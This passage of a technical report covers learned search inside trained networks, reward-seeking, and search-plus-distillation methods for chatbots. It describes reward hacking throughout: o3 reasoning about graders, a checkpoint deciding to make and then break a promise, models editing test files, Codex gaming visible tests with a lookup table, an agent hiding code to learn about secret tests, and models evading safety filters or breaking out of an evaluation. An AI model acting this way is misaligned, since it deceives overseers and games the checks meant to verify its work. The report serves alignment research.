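The two aims also give different results in the replacement test. If someone reverses the sign of every score, a system that aims at the score starts returning its worst drafts. A system that aims at quality and accounts for the reversal treats low scores as evidence of quality and returns the same drafts as before. Passing the replacement test is therefore useful only when the new reward model is better than the old one. If the developers load a worse one by mistake, the reranked chatbot will use its scores from the next question onward.

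## When a trained policy learns to search

A trained chatbot may compare alternatives before it answers, although this report has so far treated it as a system that doesn't. Training favours any weights that produce high-scoring answers, whatever computation those weights carry out. Given the question about the wine stain, one trained network might answer "Blot" directly because similar questions led to that answer in training. Another might represent blotting, soaking and bleaching, estimate how well each would work, and write about the best one. Both are amortized policies because neither runs the reward model, but the second also searches.

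### What counts as a learned optimizer

The usual definition comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019). A system is an optimizer if it internally searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective function it explicitly represents. A network that becomes an optimizer through training is a learned optimizer, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer".

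A network can meet only part of this definition. A chatbot that represents the end of its sentence while writing the beginning represents a future step, but it may never have represented a different ending. Search also requires alternatives and a standard for choosing among them.

That standard need not be the reward model. As in Turner's maze example, training can't distinguish aims that lead to the same answers, so evidence that a policy searches doesn't show what it searches for.

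### Whether a fixed number of layers is enough

In a postscript to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that the main obstacle to learned optimizers is network architecture. Direct optimization usually takes many rounds of proposing and evaluating. A standard network passes each input through a fixed number of layers, with no loop and no support for the branching that tree search needs. He concludes that a powerful optimizer would be hard to fit inside such a network, though he is unsure and expects that larger networks or new designs could change this.

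One commenter thought this too confident, because nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires and the range of possible feed-forward networks is very large. A small example supports the objection. A network could represent ten answers side by side, estimate a score for each in the next few layers, and pass on the highest-scoring one. This would be best-of-10 in a single pass, with no loop. Fixed depth mainly limits how many sequential steps a network can perform, as in a chess line where each move depends on the reply to the last.

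The same commenter suggested that language models must already do something close to search, since they imitate goal-directed people so well. Another replied that large-scale training could have produced heuristics that only look goal-directed. The best evidence comes from examining the internals of networks, because behaviour alone can't settle the disagreement.

Another objection was that language models have a loop, because each token they write becomes an input to the next pass. A network with 15 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run 15,000 layers in sequence, although only the written tokens carry results from the top of the network back to the bottom. Millidge had partly allowed for this by distinguishing optimizers within one pass from optimizers spread across several, and he suggested that the latter might hide information in the tokens. He expected this to be difficult in ordinary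 text prediction, but noted that scratchpads exist to pass such information along. The objection has become more important since 2022 because reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 now write long scratchpads before they answer.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a convenient place to look for learned search because programmers know how to write search by hand and can recognize it. The program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves, without the tree search. The network has 15 layers and chooses a move in one pass, yet its rating on the website Lichess is above 2600. It learned by imitating the results of an earlier model's tree search, but nothing in its design makes it search.

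The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move while it is still choosing the knight's move.

Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test one square at a time. They altered each position slightly in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they copied the activations for one square from the altered position into Leela's run on the original. At layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent.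 Among the squares with no obvious role, even the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

Networks of this type pass information between squares through attention heads. One head often linked the landing square of the second move to that of the first. The network has about 1.5 million such values, yet in over a tenth of the puzzles, setting this single link to zero cut the correct move's log-odds by at least 1.5. A probe (a small classifier trained on the network's activations) identified the landing square of the second move with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15 percent on a randomly initialized copy of the network.

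These results show that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose its current one, but they don't show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play. The researchers also chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, comes closer to showing search. He reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences of moves, though its look-ahead varies greatly between positions. These sequences would supply the alternatives that search requires. It is still unclear whether the network scores them against an objective and picks the best, or combines them with many other cues.

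Look-ahead inside a network also doesn't always determine its output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles that Leela "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally but is overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a planner or an explicit model of how the game works. Unlike Leela, this network has a loop, running its three layers three times before each move and carrying its internal state forward to the next.

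Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence how it acts. Their definition is close to Hubinger and colleagues', but it doesn't require an explicitly represented objective.

To find the plans, the researchers trained probes to predict, from the activations at each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the visible board. Together, their predictions form a map of arrows showing the agent's planned route and which box it plans to push to which target.

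The arrows changed as the agent computed. Several plans grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, much as in parallel bidirectional search. In one example, the arrows first traced a route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, the decoded plans matched its later behaviour better as it kept computing.

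They then changed the plans by hand. They built levels with a short and a long route. Using the patterns that the probes had learned, they adjusted the activations so that the agent represented the short route as unused and the start of the long one as its next direction. When they adjusted the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 percent of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent, compared with 27.8 and 4.1 percent for random adjustments of similar size. Adjusting the first layer changed the box's route in only 56.2 percent of trials.

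The Sokoban agent provides stronger evidence of internal search than Leela does, since it appears to form plans, reject some, and act on the rest. The evidence is weakest on how the agent evaluates plans. The cases where it drops a bad plan are illustrative examples, and nobody has located the objective it uses to compare plans. The network's loop and grid shape may also make this kind of search unusually easy to learn. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a feed-forward network that learned the same game, which supports the commenter who doubted that search needs a loop. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

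### Search in written reasoning

The evidence from inside language models is more limited. Jenner and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Pal and colleagues partly predicted a language model's future tokens from its activations at an earlier token. The study did not focus on whether these representations of future tokens influence the model's next token. It shows that a language model represents future steps, but not that it searches over them.

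A reasoning model can also search in its written text by stating an option, working out what would follow, and dropping it for another. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's revised plans with the self-corrections in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI alignment blog, 2026) describes a model that was told not to use code for intermediate calculations on a test. In its reasoning, the model considered using code anyway to make sure of the answer, noted that someone could inspect what it ran, and decided to obey. Unlike decoded future tokens, this reasoning looks like search because it contains two options, a predicted consequence, and a choice.

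The text may still misrepresent how the model chose. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the models' reasoning did not directly show why they made several harmful choices. A comment on the forum version of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* proposes that reasoning models carry out a "non-linear in context search", which a reader can't always reduce to a single story. If so, the last argument before an answer may not be the one that decided it. Editing that argument and letting the model continue would test its influence better than reading it.

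### What a searching policy aims at

In Sokoban, putting the boxes on the targets also earns the reward, so we can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it is aiming for the solved puzzle or the reward. But a language model is trained on text about graders and their mistakes, so it could learn to choose answers that a grader would like and a user would not.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built such a model at Anthropic for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a language model documents about biases in reward models and trained it to exploit some of these biases. It then exploited others it had not been trained on. The model had connected what it knew about the evaluator with what it should do, since separate habits, each reinforced by its own reward, would not explain this result.

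But the researchers supplied both the knowledge and the first exploits. The experiment shows that a policy can pursue high scores from a reward model in situations where nobody rewarded it for doing so, but not that ordinary training produces such a policy. It also doesn't show search, since a model could add a feature because it has learned that reward models score that feature highly, without comparing any answers.

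### Reasoning about graders during production training

Evidence about ordinary training comes mainly from OpenAI's o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined a capabilities-focused stage of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as reasoning about hidden tests when the user has mentioned none.

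Metagaming became more common during training, on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the model wrote that it might be in such a test 2 percent of the time at first and 20.6 percent later, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In one test, where the model could falsify safety logs, metagaming grew steadily while the amount of text stayed about the same.

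The reasoning also responded to incentives. In one version of a quiz, the model was told that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other that scoring below it would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose. This counts against the idea that the model had merely picked up a habit of writing about tests.

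However, thinking more about oversight didn't consistently change the model's actions. In a survey that tested for power-seeking, the model considered a growing range of ideas about what the environment might reward, but its rate of harmful actions ended up about where it began.

The later safety training had uneven effects:

| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released model |
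|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Quiz with a reason to underperform | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the log test, metagaming declined and harmful actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about graders. In normal use, they confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.03 percent of the ChatGPT responses they sampled.

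### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct experiment, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), adapts the replacement test. A trained policy has no separate reward model to swap, so the experiment changes the policy's beliefs about its grader, meaning any automated process that scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or a set of software tests.

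Researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos that described, for example, a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and company leaders who prefer double ones. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each side wanted and never showed a model complying, so neither copy had any behaviour to imitate.

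The opposing preference is necessary because a model might adopt the grader's style to please someone else. In early trials without that preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

Let R be the share of outputs that have some feature. The measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants it, leadership doesn't) − logit R(leadership wants it, grader doesn't)

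where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users and company leaders respectively. The gaps mostly identified the right target, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models favored the grader more strongly as training went on, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tests but uncertain on others.

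Another version concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leaders want honesty | Grader wants honesty, leaders want the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and by about 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise close to 87 percent of the time before it read any documents, so the new beliefs had their effect by making it honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite.

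One transcript of the late checkpoint's reasoning looks much like search. The model considered admitting that it could not finish the task, predicted that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down, and decided to make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript because it was striking, so it shows only that such reasoning occurs. The percentages are compatible with search but don't require it, because a policy could learn to do whatever it believes the grader likes as directly as it learns to answer French questions in French.

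Training on a flawed reward strengthened the effect. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained on coding problems until they learned to edit the test files. With one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15. A narrow habit of editing tests could account for the cheating in *Countdown-Code*, but it would not explain why these models also adopted the grader's coding style, because the documents never mentioned editing tests.

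*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar trend, in which a model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions during capabilities training. But the contrastive experiments covered a single production run, used mostly short tasks, and stopped before safety training. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found no reward-seeking in another model, that could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that it hadn't adopted the new beliefs.

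Other models also show signs of interest in graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, the model's activations showed signs of grader awareness, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so that representation was affecting its choices. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to learn about a secret set of tests. In August 2026, METR also reported that OpenAI agents that broke out of a security evaluation seemed mainly interested in how its scorer worked.

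### Telling the cases apart

A trained policy might not search at all, might search for ways to achieve the task, or might search for whatever earns reward or its evaluator's approval. Separating these cases takes evidence about the computation as well as about the aim:

| Case | Evidence from the network or its reasoning | Evidence from changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| No internal search | No rejected options that affect the choice | Behaviour persists when it no longer serves the supposed aim, or changes by a simple rule |
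| Search for task goals | Options compared by their effect on the task | Choices follow what the task requires, whatever the grader prefers |
| Search for reward or approval | Options compared by their expected grade | Choices follow the grader, even against the task or the user |

People still disagree about how to classify current models. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade* argues that Claude Opus acts from an "overpowering urge", because it is nearly impossible to get it to act on an observation that should matter to a model trying to satisfy a user or even fool a judge. That would put Opus in the first row. A reply cites Højmark and colleagues' experiments as evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader wants. The experiments are good evidence of adaptation in o3's checkpoints, but they didn't test Opus.

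Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes behaviour that seems to fit the second row. In fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic concludes that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal. But a grader would usually reward completing the task, so a model that seeks approval could behave the same way. Telling these explanations apart would require cases where the model believes the grader would reward something other than completing the user's task.

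The best evidence of search would come from changing the value a network assigns to an option without changing the option itself. Suppose researchers found that the chatbot internally assigns "Blot" and "Soak" estimated values of 1.5 and 1.0. If they raised the value of "Soak" to 2.0 and the chatbot switched to soaking, it would be choosing by comparing values. They could then separately change its beliefs about the fabric and about the grader to see which beliefs affect the values. The Sokoban experiments edited plans but not their values, while Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs without tracing how the model compared its options.

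A model that clearly seeks approval might want it for its own sake, or it might want to avoid retraining and protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish these motives, because both kinds of model follow the grader while it is watching. They should behave differently once they believe that no grader can affect them any longer, since a model with another aim would then have no reason to keep pleasing one. That belief is hard to create. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference in the prompt, some models recognized a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

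## Systems that train on search and search with trained policies

Developers can search for better answers than a policy gives on its own, then train the policy to give those answers directly. They can also train a policy against a reward model first and then search with it. The first approach has succeeded most clearly in board games, where it produced programs stronger than any human player.

### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

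*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced expert iteration, which pairs a fast neural network, the apprentice, with a slower tree search, the expert. The network guides the search by suggesting promising moves and estimating how good positions are. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first choice, and the network is then trained to imitate the search. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

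Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 50 percent and a quiet move 10 percent. A search of 100 visits finds that the capture loses a piece three moves later, so it visits the capture 15 times and the quiet move 70 times. Training moves the network's probabilities towards 15 and 70 percent. In a similar position later, the network ranks the quiet move first, and the search can use its visits to explore the moves that follow.

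The two parts make up for each other's weaknesses. As *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains, search finds a strong move for one position but learns nothing that carries over to other positions, while a network can generalize. AlphaZero used this loop with Monte Carlo tree search and games against itself. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it was stronger than the other programs in chess, shogi and Go, using the same architecture for all three. It also needed far less search, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it evaluated about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish.

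The loop suits board games because the rules score every finished game correctly. The search may overrate a position, but if the program plays on and loses, that result corrects the estimate. A chatbot's reward model gives only an estimate, even for a finished answer. If it overrates an answer that exploits its errors, nothing later in the loop reveals the mistake.

### How much of a chess search fits into a network

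Leela's move-proposing network had already shown that a network can learn strong chess by imitating a search. A Google DeepMind team took this further in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They used Stockfish 16 to score the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, which gave about 15 billion scores, and trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict them. The largest transformer evaluates each legal move once and plays the one it rates highest, without examining any continuations. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level.

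Blitz suits a network that plays without search, since its opponents have only a few minutes for a whole game, but the network didn't match Stockfish even there. The strongest chess engines still search, using networks to evaluate the positions they reach. Stockfish 16's evaluation network learned from an earlier version's estimates, so the engine combines search with the results of past evaluations.

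### Training a chatbot on its best drafts

For a chatbot, best-of-n sampling can take the place of the tree search. Developers sample several drafts for each training prompt, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the chatbot to make those drafts more probable. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the fine-tuned chatbot would need only one draft to match the output of best-of-n sampling. This is a form of distillation, training a policy to reproduce the outputs of a slower procedure.

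In practice, imitating the winners can be inefficient. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* tried it on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using the best of eight drafts, and found only a marginal improvement. This method ignores the other seven drafts. The paper's own method, BoNBoN, also learns from the worst one. If the base policy were replaced by an exact best-of-n policy, the log-odds of the best draft against the worst would rise on average by

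(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

or about 18.1 for eight drafts. BoNBoN trains the policy to produce this change. On its own, this target leaves a loophole, because training can lower the probability of both drafts as long as the worst one falls further. The lost probability tended to go to very long responses. BoNBoN therefore also rewards the policy for keeping the winner probable.

The resulting chatbot beat the base policy in about 85 percent of comparisons, close to the 89 percent (8/9) expected of best-of-8. Chatbots trained with DPO to a similar win rate wrote responses nearly twice as long. These experiments used a reward model's scores as the ground truth, so they show that training can imitate selection well, but not that people would prefer the selected answers.

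*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to match the best-of-n distribution by minimizing two KL divergences. One penalizes the policy for rarely giving responses that best-of-n often gives, and minimizing it amounts to imitating the responses that best-of-n selects. The other penalizes the policy for giving responses that best-of-n rarely gives. It is minimized by a policy-gradient method with a KL penalty, where the reward is the logarithm of a response's percentile among the base policy's responses.

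With this reward, moving a draft from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3, while moving it from the 90th to the 99th adds only 0.1, so training mostly teaches the policy to avoid bad answers. An enormous raw score also can't raise an exploit's reward above that of the top percentile. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes their method more robust to reward hacking. The method should help against exploits with very high scores, but an exploit that only narrowly outscores good answers still ranks first.

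BOND can also work in rounds. If a policy already reproduces best-of-m, the chance that one of its drafts falls below percentile u of the base policy's rewards is u^m, and the chance that n of them all do is u^(mn). Choosing the best of n drafts from this policy is therefore the same as choosing the best of m · n drafts from the base policy. Ten rounds of distilling best-of-2 would reproduce best-of-1,024 without requiring 1,024 drafts for any prompt.

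The practical version, J-BOND, draws one draft from the current policy and two from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of recent policies. The policy's draft receives a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor drafts, and zero otherwise. A median draft scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4, which equals log 0.5, the correct value for the 50th percentile.

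On Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, J-BOND gained more reward for a given KL divergence than an ordinary policy-gradient method at any of four penalty strengths. Its reward also kept rising throughout training. But both results are for the proxy reward, which also keeps rising during overoptimization. Ten rounds of mild selection favour exploits as strongly as one round of severe selection.

Developers could avoid the drafts by training on the labellers' comparisons directly, as DPO does. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compared the two approaches on summarization. The researchers trained one policy by applying DPO to the comparisons. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 new summaries per prompt, and applied DPO to the best and worst. Both policies had 1.4 billion parameters and took the same number of training steps. GPT-4o chose the first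 policy's summaries over human-written ones 49.7 percent of the time, and the second's 56.1 percent of the time.

The reward model contained no information beyond the original comparisons, but the paper suggests that the gain was possible because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a simple standard, and training then has to consider only policies that do well by that standard. If so, the policy also inherits any omissions in that standard.

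### What happens to the objective and the exploits

After distillation, the chatbot no longer runs the reward model, so it fails the consultation and replacement tests even though it may give the same answers as a system that passes them. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites as an advantage of undistilled best-of-n that developers can respond to changed preferences by updating only the reward model.

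The reward model's errors remain after distillation. In the earlier example, one draft in 1,000 is a worthless exploit that outscores everything else. Best-of-16 writes 16 drafts per question and returns the exploit on about 1.6 percent of questions. A policy that perfectly distills best-of-16 returns it equally often while writing only one draft.

In practice, distillation can also spread an exploit to prompts where the search never selected it, because the network uses the same weights for every prompt. In the Countdown-Code experiments, a small share of cheating solutions in the imitation data was enough for later reinforcement learning to make some models cheat heavily.

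Distillation lets developers inspect the dataset of selected drafts before training begins and remove the exploits they find, as Khalifa and colleagues did. Ordinary reinforcement learning offers fewer opportunities to do this, since each update changes the policy that writes the next drafts.

Some developers distill the search process itself by training a model on text that includes false starts, checks and corrections, in the hope that it will learn to search in its written reasoning. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compare this with methods that use a reward, either in reinforcement learning or in search. They find that if a model may write H tokens and learns from n examples, the worst-case shortfall of pure imitation grows as H/√n, while a simple method that uses rewards falls short by at most about H/n.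 If n grows in proportion to H, the shortfall of imitation grows as √H, while the limit on the reward-based method's shortfall stays constant.

The difference arises because successful search texts vary in length and style. A model trained by imitation has to copy both slow and fast ones, while training with a reward can favour those that reach the answer sooner. The proof requires that the base policy's solutions vary widely and that the policy has a reasonable chance of doing better than its own average. In an experiment on maths problems, s1, a model trained to imitate reasoning texts, did worse than simple best-of-n search across a range of token budgets.

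### Searching with a policy that has already learned the score

The reverse order is simple to set up. Developers train a chatbot against a reward model, then use the same reward model to choose among its drafts. Suppose training reaches the tilted distribution with weight τ₁, and soft best-of-n then applies a second tilt with weight τ₂. With enough drafts, the output distribution is proportional to

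π0(y) · exp(r(y)/τ₁) · exp(r(y)/τ₂) = π0(y) · exp(r(y) · (1/τ₁ + 1/τ₂))

If both weights are 1, the result is the same as training with a weight of 0.5. Both the true part of the score and the error count twice. If the reward model overrates an answer by 2 points, the error multiplies that answer's odds by 7.4 after training and by about 55 once search is added.

In the exploit example, if the chatbot has already learned to reproduce best-of-16, choosing among 16 of its drafts amounts to best-of-256. The system then returns the exploit on 23 percent of questions, and the average true reward is 0.77, below the peak of 0.94 that the base policy reaches with about 31 drafts. This can surprise a developer, because 16 drafts seem safe when the base policy's peak is at 31. With the trained chatbot, two drafts would have been about right.

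Searching with a different reward model from the one used in training could work much better. Suppose the two models' exploits are equally rare, and each model scores the other's exploits correctly. Training on the first model then makes the second model's exploits even rarer, and searching with the second discards nearly all of the first model's exploits. This benefit depends on the models making different errors, which is less likely if developers fitted both to the same labels.

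This arithmetic assumes that training reaches its ideal target. A real policy may have moved towards unusual responses that the reward model scores unreliably, which would make the second round of selection riskier. Training can also leave fewer distinct answers to choose from, so generating extra drafts may take more compute for a smaller improvement.

### One reward for training and search

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search*, argue for sharing. Their system, AIRL-S, trains a process reward model and a policy together, then uses that process reward model to guide search. It needs no labels for individual steps. Instead, a network called a discriminator learns to tell steps in the policy's correct solutions from steps in its current output. For a step with learned score f, the discriminator estimates the probability that it came from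 a correct solution as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(step))

and the step's reward is log(D/(1 − D)), which simplifies to f − log π(step). With a perfect discriminator, exp(f) is the step's probability in the collection of correct solutions. If those solutions take a step 30 percent of the time and the policy takes it 10 percent of the time, the reward is log 3, or 1.1. The reward falls to zero when the policy catches up, and below zero if it starts to overuse the step.

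Because this reward changes during training, some exploits should be harder to sustain than under a fixed reward model. If the policy repeats a meaningless step too often, that step soon identifies a solution as the policy's own output, and its reward drops. This protects less against bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, because the system adds those solutions to its collection. Half of the training objective comes from checking final answers, so the policy never depends on the learned reward alone.

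On three maths benchmarks, the trained policy averaged 55.3 percent with a single answer and 61.3 percent with 64 answers. PRIME, a related method, rose from 50.2 to 55.6 percent. Jin and colleagues also used their process reward model to search with three other policies, and it did better than process reward models trained on labelled steps.

The system achieved these gains with weighted voting. It scores each solution by its lowest step score, adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer, and returns the answer with the highest total, so one badly overrated solution has limited influence. In a comparison of five ways of choosing the answer, the two that relied on a single top-scoring solution were the least accurate. Weighted voting beat an ordinary majority vote, so the scores were useful.

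Jin and colleagues say that their method mitigates reward hacking, but their main experiments measure accuracy. They don't compare the learned score with correctness as the search gets wider, which is how Gao and colleagues detected overoptimization. The results support sharing a reward between training and search when that reward is updated during training and tied to checked answers, but they are weaker evidence for reusing an ordinary reward model fitted once to people's preferences.

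### Longer searches by coding agents

Coding agents search on a larger scale by writing a program, testing it, and revising it many times. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents 30 tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would, without adding requirements. The difference between the two pass rates measures how far success on the visible tests overstates the program's quality.

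An outer search decided which version of the program to develop next. One strategy, AIDE, builds a tree of versions and expands the most promising. Another revises a single version repeatedly, and a third does the same but keeps the best version so far. With all three, the programs came close to passing every visible test, but the gap for Claude Code, one of the agents, was 43 to 48 percentage points under each strategy.

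More search did not reliably close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap grew in the later steps, and the worst cases often got worse. In one run, for example, Codex wrote a genuine 7,900-line C compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to stored outputs. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it over the compiler.

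Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, though an agent that tried honestly and failed to build a coherent program would show the same gap between visible and hidden test scores. Making the visible tests harder cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but raised it by 25 points on the compiler.

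The experiment shows that an outer search can discard better work in favor of work that scores higher. If developers have also trained an agent to pass visible tests, the search optimizes for passing such tests again. The proxy is a set of tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about the particular errors of learned reward models.

### What developers have done in practice

Sessa and colleagues report that Google used J-BOND, a distillation method, to fine-tune the released models Gemma 1.1 and versions of two related families, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma. Users of these models get a single answer with the usual amount of compute because training has built the selection into the weights.

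Anthropic described the other arrangement when it announced Claude 4 in May 2025. Its highest scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, came from running several attempts in parallel. Anthropic discarded attempts that broke the visible tests and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 72.7 to 80.2 percent. This was a benchmark procedure, so it doesn't show that ordinary users' answers go through the same selection. The risk of counting errors twice would also depend on whether the scoring model had helped to train Claude.

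### Paying in training or paying per answer

Distillation takes more compute than search at first but less for each answer. The summarization experiment with BoNBoN had 14,764 training prompts, so drawing eight drafts for each takes about 118,000 drafts. Best-of-8 needs seven more drafts per question than a distilled policy. Distillation therefore makes up for its training drafts after about 17,000 questions, which is a small number for a popular chatbot, and somewhat later once the compute for training updates is included. Search makes more sense for rare, valuable questions, or when the reward model changes often.

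Developers who plan to search can also train the policy for it. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) reduces the training weight of problems that repeated attempts would solve anyway. If a model solves a problem half the time, at least one of 64 attempts will almost certainly succeed, so the method gives that problem a weight near zero. A problem the model solves once in 100 attempts keeps about 72 percent of its usual weight.

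They tested this on competition maths with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one attempt was correct:

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.8 | 46.3 | 53.7 | 59.8 |
| Aimed at 16 attempts | 14.5 | 50.9 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Aimed at 64 attempts | 13.5 | 49.4 | 59.3 | 67.6 |

The model trained for 16 attempts needed only 32 to match what the standard model achieved with 64, so a change in training halved the computation at inference. According to Ousherovitch and Tewari, the reweighting adds no computation to training. However, accuracy with a single attempt fell by 1.3 points for the model trained for 16 attempts and 2.3 points for the one trained for 64. The standard errors are about 1.6 points, so the exact size of these losses is uncertain.

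In these figures, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. A system that has to pick one answer with an imperfect reward model would keep only part of the gain, and having 64 attempts would give it more chances to pick a wrong answer that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.
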